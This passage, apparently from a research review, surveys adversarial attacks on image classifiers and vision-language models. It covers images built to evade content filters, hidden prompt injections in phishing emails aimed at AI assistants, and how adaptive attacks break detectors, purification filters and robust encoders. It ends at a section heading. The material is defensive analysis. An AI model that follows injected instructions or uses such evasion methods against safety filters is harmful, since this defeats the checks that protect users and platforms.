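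The researchers ran all the pictures through four detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and 35.6% evaded all four. This figure overstates how well such edits work in general, because the researchers counted only pictures that had evaded at least one detector. The tests also don't show which filters the two sites had used on the pictures. Still, the pictures were online despite the ban, and they deceived learned vision systems in the tests.

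Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures with almost invisible changes that evaded all four detectors, and found none. To check their search tool, they used a gradient method to make 200 test pictures that fooled Yahoo's public detector, and the tool caught 196. They concluded that the criminals probably relied on a fixed set of edits. However, their criteria would have excluded a picture calculated to fool only one of the four detectors.

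Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google report in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) that people manipulate images to evade filters "daily and at scale". They built a test with 22 kinds of conspicuous alteration, similar to those they had seen people use against Google's classifiers. Training models to resist small perturbations did not help against these alterations, which supports the complaint that researchers had designed defences against the wrong kind of attacker.

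Gilmer and colleagues note that spammers have long put their advertisements inside images designed to avoid automatic detection. But some of these images may only have had to get past a filter that reads the text of an email, so they are weaker evidence that anyone deceived a vision model.

The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made obscuring a licence plate a crime, raising it from a traffic infraction to a second-degree misdemeanour. According to WIOD's *New License Plate Law Imposes Stricter Penalties For Obscured Plates* (2025), offenders face a $500 fine and up to 60 days in jail, and the ban includes coatings and reflective material. Jax Today (2025) reports that making or selling an obscuring device is a more serious misdemeanour, and that using one to commit a crime or escape arrest is a felony.

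Florida's new license plate law took effect on 1 October 2025. In WOGX's *New Florida license plate law*, a police department says the law targets people who hide or flip their plates and will help automated systems read plates properly. The law is evidence that drivers try to avoid identification, but a flipped plate hides the number from people as well as from software.

Carscoops describes a decal that is closer to an adversarial patch. An experimenter named Jordan designed it to interfere with automated plate readers while leaving the numbers visible to people. This was a demonstration, and Carscoops doesn't link it to any crime, but it considers the Florida law broad enough to cover the decal. The law covers anything that prevents a camera from recording a plate's main features, so the decal may be illegal even if people can still read the plate.

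Some companies sell clothing with patterns meant to confuse systems that recognize faces or detect people. The sales show that customers want to avoid cameras, but they don't show that the clothes work on the cameras customers pass. The printed patch that hid people from one detector in 2019 worked poorly on detectors with a different design.

Attackers have also begun to write text aimed at AI systems. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails contained an ordinary lure for the recipient and hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe the message as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article does not report that any assistant followed the instructions. The hidden instructions were text in the email's code, so the case shows a motive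 for prompt injection but is not evidence of how often attackers put instructions in images.

### Why missing reports prove little

When a malformed picture breaks a decoder, the program may crash and leave a log, as happened with the WebP flaw. A model that misreads a valid picture finishes normally and records a wrong answer that looks like any other mistake. If the attack was on a content filter, the record may show only that the filter classified the picture as harmless.

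To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the exact file the model received, but a service may have resized it, compressed it again or deleted it. Even with the file, the investigator might not have the original image to compare it with, and faint noise can have innocent causes. Incident databases depend largely on someone recognising the harm and reporting it, and a written account of a wrong answer is of little use without the image.

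Suppose attackers have used calculated perturbations n times, and each attack independently has a chance r of being recognised and reported. The chance of no reports at all is

(1 − r)^n

If only one attack in 1,000 is reported, there is a 61% chance that 500 attacks would produce no reports. Someone who initially thought 500 attacks and no attacks equally likely should, after seeing no reports, lower the probability of 500 attacks only from 50% to 38%. But if one in ten is reported, even 50 attacks would have only a 0.5% chance of producing no reports. Nobody knows what fraction of attacks is reported, and it probably differs between attacks that get a forbidden picture past a filter and attacks that make a shopping assistant recommend the wrong watch.

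The search by Yuan and colleagues is much better evidence than an empty database, because they had tested whether their tool could find what they were looking for. But the pictures they searched date from 2018 or earlier, before OpenAI released CLIP and before people started asking Grok whether photographs were genuine.

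## Why can a filter not clean the picture before the model sees it?

In 2023, attackers sent iPhones WebP images that violated the format's written specification. A service can reject such files or rebuild them from their pixels. A perturbed photograph is a valid file that is harmful only because a model makes a mistake on it, and another model may interpret the same picture correctly.

A filter in front of the model has no rule to enforce. To establish with certainty that someone had perturbed a photograph of ivory to pass as resin, the filter would have to identify the ivory, which is the model's task. Engineers have tried to get around this by altering every picture in the hope of destroying any perturbation, or by looking for traces that perturbations might leave.

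### Fewer colours and smoother pixels

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, removes detail that a person hardly needs. One version rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, which should erase small changes to many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which should erase large changes to a few pixels.

Rounding erases less than one might expect. Suppose the filter keeps eight levels per colour, about 36 steps apart. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 108, both round to 109 and the change disappears. But if he raises a value from 88 to 96, the first rounds to 73 and the second to 109, so the filter turns a change of 8 into a change of 36. If the picture's values lie evenly across the range, a change of 8 crosses a boundary for about 22% of them, and the average change after filtering is

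22% × 36.4 ≈ 8

The filter's rounding passes on the attacker's whole change, but in fewer and larger pieces. This may be enough for the attacker, although the rounding also adds errors that make the attack harder.

Xu and colleagues also built a detector from the two filters. It runs the classifier on the unsqueezed picture and on both squeezed versions, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. In the marketplace example, the altered photograph scored 44% for ivory, 54% for resin and 2% for wood. If squeezing brought back the unaltered photograph's scores of 72%, 27% and 1%, the differences would add up to 56 percentage points.

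In the first tests, the attacks took no account of the filters. On a test set that was half adversarial, the detector was right 99.74% of the time, and squeezing alone let the classifier correctly recognise 84% to 100% of the adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Against the settings that Xu and colleagues had found best, these attacks produced a successful adversarial example for every picture tried.

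The table shows the average size of the change they needed. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding | 3.86 (2 levels) | 0.945 (8 levels) |
| Median | 1.29 (3 × 3 pixels) | 0.205 (2 × 2 pixels) |

Rounding made the attack harder. On CIFAR-10, the typical change rose from about one step out of 255 per value to about four, which He and colleagues still considered imperceptible. The median filter, which works well against image-scaling attacks, gave no protection. A larger 5-by-5-pixel median filter made digits easier to attack.

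Combining weak filters didn't help much. A detector that combined rounding with another filter was only slightly harder to evade than one that used rounding alone. Evading three unrelated detectors at once needed barely more distortion than evading the strongest of them.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that was not designed to fool the detectors. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers had believed, because the original tests had used weaker attacks. One detector, which monitored the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered pictures.

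All ten detectors failed against attackers who had full knowledge of them. Many detectors produce a score that depends on the pixels, just as the classifier does, so an attacker can look for a change that gets past the detector and misleads the classifier at the same time. One detector was a classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks designed without regard to it but none of those designed to evade it, which needed changes only 10% larger. Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little, since an attacker who trained his own version on different pictures succeeded 98% of the time.

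Some of the traces were artifacts of the test pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that perturbed digits differed from normal ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner found that these components mostly described the border of the picture. Each digit sits in the middle of its frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks had changed them slightly. An attacker can avoid this trace by leaving the border alone. CIFAR-10 photographs showed no detectable difference in these components. Another detector relied on the assumption that adversarial examples would be improbable when measured at the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, they scored as more probable than the originals 80% of the time.

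The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They traced the failure to the formula their attack was optimising, changed the formula, and got past this detector too.

### Filters that hide the gradient

Guo and colleagues tested five ways of altering a picture before classification. Three were ordinary operations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression, which stores the finest patterns only roughly and so may lose faint noise. The fourth dropped random pixels and filled the gaps smoothly, and the fifth rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean pictures. Xie and colleagues resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at random within a slightly larger frame. Song and colleagues'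 PixelDefend replaced each picture with a similar one that was more probable under a generative model trained on ordinary pictures.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested these filters with attacks that took them into account.

| Filter | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best of Guo and colleagues' five methods | over 60% | 0% |
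| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The filters had seemed strong because they disrupted the attacker's calculation. A graph of rounded values against original values looks like a staircase. Each step is flat, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. But the staircase still rises overall, so an attacker can follow its general slope instead. Athalye and colleagues call such a gradient obfuscated, because the filter hides the direction of the attack without removing the weakness.

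An evaluator can usually recover the direction because a usable filter has to leave ordinary pictures recognisable. If g is the filter and f the model, then

g(x) ≈ x, so f(g(x)) responds to changes in x much as f does

The evaluator can use a smooth stand-in for the filter to estimate how to alter the picture, and run the real filter to see whether the attack works. A filter could make that estimate unreliable by changing pictures drastically, but then the model would probably misread ordinary pictures too.

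Random filters hide the gradient in a different way, since the attacker can't know which version of the picture the model will receive. But he needs only the average effect of a change, which he can estimate from a small sample of versions. This is called expectation over transformation, and it is the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. Xie and colleagues' filter has 12,528 possible versions, and they argued that an attack covering many of them would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it using expectation over transformation with a budget of about 8/255. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

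"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and six of these failed completely and one partly. The other two trained the model on adversarial examples, and the researchers could not disprove their claims.

Adding a filter can weaken a fairly robust model. One defence, thermometer encoding, changed how the network received each pixel value. Its designers combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with about 50% for the same kind of training without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used to produce the training examples, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks.

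Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails sometimes, even though an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture.

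Researchers then began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these five signs of hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. The signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still hide its gradients.

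### Why adaptive tests also went wrong

By 2020, researchers had taken the criticism seriously. Designers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the newer defences were better. They picked thirteen from three leading conferences, choosing them for variety, and reported on every one. They circumvented all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

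The researchers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack a poor objective, so even optimising it perfectly would not reliably have made the model give a wrong answer. In some cases, the gradient was so erratic that a black-box method did better than one that followed it.

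Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. This makes the results hard to trust even when everyone is honest. A single working attack is enough to break a defence, so the designer has to show that none exists, but the designer has usually spent far more effort on building the defence than on trying to break it. When a paper calls a defence "robust to adaptive attacks", it means that one team tried to break it and failed, which is weak evidence unless the paper explains how hard they tried.

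### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Noticing that something is wrong with a picture may be nearly as hard as working out what it originally showed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a good detector can, in principle, be turned into a good classifier.

Suppose a detector is robust up to a budget of 8/255. It labels the original picture x correctly, and for any altered version within 8/255 it either gives the right label or rejects the picture. Now someone submits a picture x̂ that differs from x by at most 4/255. If the detector accepts x̂, we use its label. If it rejects x̂, we search all the pictures within 4/255 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that picture, x′. The search can't come up empty, because the original x is among the candidates. The label must also be right, because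 x′ is never too far from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

A detector that works when each pixel value changes by at most ε can be turned into a classifier that works for changes of up to ε/2, with no extra training data. The same reasoning applies to the codes that protect digital messages, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

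No computer could complete the search. Each pixel value has nine possible levels within four steps of its current one, so for a picture with 150,528 pixel values, the number of candidates has more than 143,000 digits. The theorem therefore doesn't give anyone a practical classifier, and one could object that a practical detector might still be much easier to build than a practical classifier.

Tramèr replies that computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can already produce a model that gets every training picture right under attack, but the model does much worse on new pictures. This suggests that it needs more data, yet the theorem shows that a robust detector would provide a robust classifier without any extra data. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows for certain whether unlimited computing would help, so the argument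 gives a reason to doubt impressive detectors but doesn't prove that they are impossible.

It also gives a quick way to check whether the claims made for a detector are plausible. Tramèr compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best classifiers at half the budget, and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows four of the 14 detectors.

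| Detector | Pictures | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of these claims came from tests with fixed attacks. A claim can pass the check and still be wrong, as with the detector by Roth and colleagues, which Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented the year before along with twelve other defences.

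Results for defences with mathematical proofs fit the theory closely. The best such classifier in the comparison was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of up to 4/255, and the best such detector on 37% against changes of up to 8/255. Letting a defence reject pictures seems to double the size of the changes it can handle, which is useful but far less than many detector papers claimed.

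The theorem requires a measure of distance under which two changes made in sequence never move a picture farther than the sum of their sizes. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the area they cover, which doesn't meet this condition, so the result does not extend to patches. The theorem also concerns only detectors meant to handle every change within the budget, not a check for one particular trace, such as text that appears only when the picture is shrunk.

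### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

The most promising recent filters use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures until it can produce a new one from noise alone. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes a filter called DiffPure, which adds a small amount of noise to the incoming picture and then has the diffusion model reconstruct a clean one. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the model should restore only what belongs in a natural picture, a process researchers call purification.

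The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation without destroying the picture's content. Even noise that looks overwhelming may not be enough. Suppose the perturbation changes each of 150,528 values by 8 steps and the noise typically changes each by 64, eight times as much. As in the linear example, deliberate changes add up while random ones mostly cancel out. In the direction of the perturbation, the noise contributes only about √150,528 × 64, or 25,000, while the perturbation contributes 150,528 × 8, or 1.2 million. A network that combines many pixels can therefore still detect the pattern. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of DiffPure, which reconstructs the picture from a noisy version that still contains the perturbation.

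DiffPure's first results looked strong. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the filter's designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They tried to estimate gradients through the filter, but DiffPure combines most of the features that had misled evaluators before. It is random, and it runs a network many times in a row, so the gradient takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong.

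Later attacks computed the gradient through the whole chain of steps, in segments to save memory. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, concludes from them that adaptive attacks can break diffusion-based defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) cites an attack that left a diffusion purifier with 42.15% accuracy at a budget of only 4/255. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 70.64%, since the two tests may have used different pictures, but it is too low for a filter that removes perturbations. The same paper reports that one attack on a purifier took about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, after which the researchers gave up on further experiments of that kind.

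The long computing time needed to attack a purifier discourages testers, and it may discourage some attackers too. Athalye and colleagues objected to counting this as robustness, arguing that a model is no safer when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The slowest purifiers add much more time than that. But an attacker may need only one picture, while an evaluator needs hundreds to calculate a success rate.

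Designers of newer purifiers generally know about adaptive attacks, but they don't all use the strongest ones. *VideoPure* (2025), which purifies video, used four adaptive attacks, including one built specifically against diffusion purification. *NADD* (2026) also used adaptive attacks, averaging over 20 random runs of the filter, on 512 pictures. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) used AutoAttack, with gradients through the full purifier, to allow a comparison with models trained on adversarial examples. That makes sense for the comparison, but the paper also reports that several studies found AutoAttack too lenient on diffusion models and that another method tests them better, so its results probably overstate the purifier's robustness.

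### Filters for vision-language models

Filters for vision-language models (VLMs), which handle both pictures and text, have had less scrutiny. The 2026 survey found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, one such defence, but it called the question "unaddressed". Nobody seems to have seriously tried to break CoDefend, so its record is not evidence that it would survive an adaptive attack.

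*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) did test its detector against adaptive attacks. The detector is based on the idea that a perturbation which pushes a picture towards a wrong label might also disturb how the picture relates to other concepts. It compares the picture's CLIP embedding with those of 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on, then does the same for three slightly shifted, blurred or recoloured copies. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, including how evenly they are spread and how much they change between copies, and a small network turns these numbers into a suspicion score.

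They measured success with the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for similar versions of one CLIP-style encoder.

| Pictures | Attack | Attack ignores the detector | Attack takes it into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 98.9% | 82.4% |
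| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner's method | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight warping of the picture | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| STL-10 | Projected gradient descent | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| STL-10 | Carlini and Wagner's method | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| STL-10 | Slight warping of the picture | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. On a third collection, Tiny-ImageNet, a detector that used only the model's confidence did about as well with the same encoder, and nobody would expect that detector to stop an informed attacker. The last column matters more, and a score of 76.9% there means that a clean picture looks more suspicious than an adversarial one almost a quarter of the time. The detector did better than the four older methods in the comparison, which scored between 61.7% and 78.4% under attacks aimed at them.

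Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how their adaptive attack worked or how long they ran it, so a stronger one might well lower these figures. All three collections contain only small pictures, and they attacked CLIP-style models directly rather than commercial assistants. The detector must run the encoder four times per picture, which took about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for the confidence check.

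### What filters achieve, and what they cost

Even a weak filter can work well against the many attackers who will not know or care which filter they face. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tested DiffPure and a newer purifier on adversarial examples made for an ordinary classifier, without regard to any filter, and found that both restored much of the lost accuracy. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested caught 95% of the strong attacks on CIFAR-10 that were not designed to evade it. Crawford and colleagues found that small random changes can also undo perturbations that rely on one network's quirks.

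Filters can also make a successful attack harder. On CIFAR-10, rounding colours forced attackers to make changes four times as large, and larger changes are easier to see. An attacker who has only a surrogate model must also guess which filter the company uses, or find a perturbation that works against several.

However, the perturbations that work on commercial models seem fairly sturdy. Zhang and colleagues report that theirs survived common kinds of image degradation, and that a screenshot of an altered picture was enough to mislead reverse image search. They add that even a defence that stopped 95% of attempts might not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

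A filter makes a service worse at handling ordinary pictures. Smoothing before resizing lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in Lohn's test, which most services could accept. Detectors can do far more harm by flagging ordinary pictures as attacks. To catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, two of the detectors from 2017 had to flag 40% of unaltered pictures. A detector from 2021 was supposed to miss at most 19% of adaptive attacks while rejecting up to 20% of ordinary pictures, and Tramèr considered even that performance implausibly good.

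Because attacks are rare, false alarms soon outnumber detected attacks. Suppose the marketplace receives 10,000 photographs, of which ten are adversarial. A detector with the 2017 rates would catch seven of the ten and flag 3,996 ordinary photographs. The response-profile detector did much better in a test with projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, catching 93% of attacks that were not designed to evade it, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, it would catch nine of the ten and flag about 500 ordinary photographs. The marketplace could pay people to check every flagged photograph, or raise the detection threshold and let more attacks through.

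## How much protection do robust training and mathematical guarantees give?

Filters don't fix the weakness in the model itself, but engineers can also change the model. They can train it on adversarial examples, or take its most common answer across many altered copies of each picture. The second method lets them prove that a small enough change to a picture can't alter the answer. Training on adversarial examples has held up much better than filters. In the two most common tests, the best models still recognise roughly 60% to 74% of pictures under strong attack. But those tests allow only small changes, and the proofs usually cover even smaller ones.

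### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture instead:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

The maximum inside the brackets is the problem the attacker tries to solve, and E is the average over the training pictures. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The program alters a batch of pictures to mislead the current network, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance on them. It then creates new perturbations for the next batch using the updated network, since those that misled the old one may no longer work.

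Suppose one set of weights gives the correct category a probability of 90% on a clean picture and 5% on its worst altered version, while another gives 75% and 50%. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the clean picture, so it favors the first set, whose loss is 0.11 rather than 0.29. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst altered version, which is 3.00 for the first set and 0.69 for the second. It therefore favors the second set, despite that set's lower probability for the correct category on the clean picture.

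Robust training on CIFAR-10 usually attacks each picture in ten steps, which makes every round of training take nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Robust models also need more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model mostly on pictures from an image generator, about 300 million in all.

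Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one. Their method, AdvXL, saves time by using shrunken pictures and weak attacks for most of the training, and full-size pictures and stronger attacks only in a short final stage. Their largest model still took about 12 times as much computing as the previous best, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

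### The best scores so far

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models by the share of test pictures they classify correctly under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. With few exceptions, it excludes defences that are random, block the gradient or run a search for every picture, because these often only make the attack harder to compute. The table shows its best published entries and AdvXL, which RobustBench does not list.

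| Pictures | Budget | Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Best in RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Best in RobustBench | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Ordinary | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Best in RobustBench | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

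Going from 0% to 74% is an achievement, but progress has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 entry from 2019 already scored 59.5%. The leading entry dates from 2024, and the ranking still had nothing newer in July 2026.

The scores are also upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. Small differences between leading models mean little. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.3% for a CIFAR-10 model that RobustBench lists at 73.1%.

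The size of the change allowed in each test matters more. The ImageNet tests allow changes of up to 4/255, whereas the attacks on commercial models described earlier mostly used 8/255 or 16/255. An attacker who isn't trying to hide the change can make even larger ones.

### The price on ordinary pictures

The table makes robust models look almost as accurate as ordinary ones on clean pictures, because it compares the best robust models with fairly weak ordinary ones. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. About half the matches were only approximate, but all the ImageNet ones were exact. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the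 best ordinary model of any design.

Non-robust features would explain much of this loss, because adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them, leaving it with less information for classifying images.

If the marketplace's filter lost 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, it would misread about 850 more of the 10,000 photographs in order to resist some of the ten adversarial ones. A filter that only has to tell ivory from everything else would probably lose less accuracy than a model with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and not every mistake would change the decision. But a company that sees few attacks could easily conclude that a robust model isn't worth the extra errors.

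The loss of accuracy on clean images has been shrinking. Bunzel found that new robust ImageNet models averaged 60.3% clean accuracy in 2020 and 77.4% in 2024.

### Would more computing close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 models of different sizes, on different amounts of data, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect training pictures, it has the form

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

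where N is the size of the model, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. More computing shrinks the first two terms, but E remains. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is at least a hundred million times what their best model needed. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, but it makes a strong case that progress will have to come from better methods.

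To find out why accuracy was predicted to stop at 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming they would also have recognised every picture the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. In some cases a horse no longer looked like a horse, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. A budget of 8/255 can be enough to change what a 32-by-32-pixel picture shows, at least when the attacker has to defeat a robust network.

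The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid for this reason. Without them, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and nobody designed the perturbations to fool people, so the estimate for people may be too high.

AdvXL was still improving on ImageNet at the largest scale tested, but further gains already required a lot more computing. The largest version used 60% more computing than the next largest and raised accuracy from 69.8% to 71.0%.

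Even a model that resists small changes to an image may not classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed. For example, they searched for a picture that one model confidently labeled a lion and the other a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

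When a model had helped to shape a picture, its answer matched a person's choice about half the time, mostly because of the study's design. The two models always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them had to agree with the person, and the average had to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't describe ordinary photographs, but they show that the models' boundaries between categories differ from ours.

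### Robust encoders for vision-language models

In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call adversarial training impractical for large VLMs because it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unmanipulated images. Engineers can avoid much of the computation by retraining only the image encoder and putting it back into the otherwise unchanged VLM.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, describe two established ways of doing this with CLIP. TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels, and trains the encoder to keep an altered picture's embedding close to that of the right category name. This works for classification but carries over poorly to captions and questions. FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, F_0, and trains the new encoder F to imitate it even under attack:

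minimise E[max over δ of ‖F(x + δ) − F_0(x)‖²]

The new embeddings stay close to the old ones, so the language model can use them without further training.

*Robust-LLaVA* goes further by using an encoder trained on a very large scale to resist attacks. The table shows scores from one of the paper's tests.

| Encoder | Clean pictures | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75.7 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
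| FARE | 66.7 | 44.7 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 68.0 | 59.9 | 52.1 | 41.3 |

When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range, the best encoder in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) kept most of its score and beat ordinary CLIP by 25 points. At 8/255, its lead was only 7.5 points, about as much as the encoder lost on clean pictures.

The attack matters as much as the budget, though. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports two sets of results at 8/255. In the harsher one, ordinary CLIP fell from 75.5 to 0, FARE from 67.1 to 19.1, and the best robust encoder from 72.4 to 37.6. Robust encoders clearly help against a strong attack, but even the best one lost about half its score, and FARE lost more than two thirds.

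Robust training can lower scores on clean pictures by more than it did in these tests. *AdPO* (2025) reports clean-picture scores on one task of 88.3 for TeCoA and 115.5 for ordinary CLIP, on a scale that can exceed 100. As the perturbations grew, TeCoA's score fell to 50.9 and then 35.3, while CLIP's fell to 4.0 and then 3.1.

These encoders also do worse against newer attacks. On one collection of pictures, an attack called VEAttack left TeCoA with a score of 43.9 and FARE with 51.1. *PA-Attack* (2026) cut these to 25.8 and 47.5, so much of TeCoA's earlier score was due to the weakness of VEAttack. Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning is based on the view that FARE is vulnerable because it only compares pictures with pictures, while the best attacks on VLMs target the link between a picture and its description. It therefore also pulls an altered picture's embedding towards the original caption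 and away from the most similar wrong one.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the training to CLIP's text encoder. However, it trains the image and text encoders separately, and warns that an attack on the picture and the text together might still work.

A robust encoder makes the product that uses it harder to attack, but publishing the encoder may make other products easier to attack, because attackers can use it as a surrogate. *VEAttack* (2025) found that pictures made to mislead FARE, a robust encoder, reduced the average performance of models with ordinary CLIP encoders by 58.5%, while pictures made to mislead ordinary CLIP had little effect on robust encoders. One possible explanation is that a robust encoder has fewer quirks of its own, so an attacker must change patterns that other models also use.

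Zhang and colleagues, whose simple attacks misled commercial models in 2026, call visual robustness "still largely unsolved". Results for public encoders support this, as even the best ones make many more mistakes on pictures manipulated at the budget Zhang and colleagues used than on clean pictures.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

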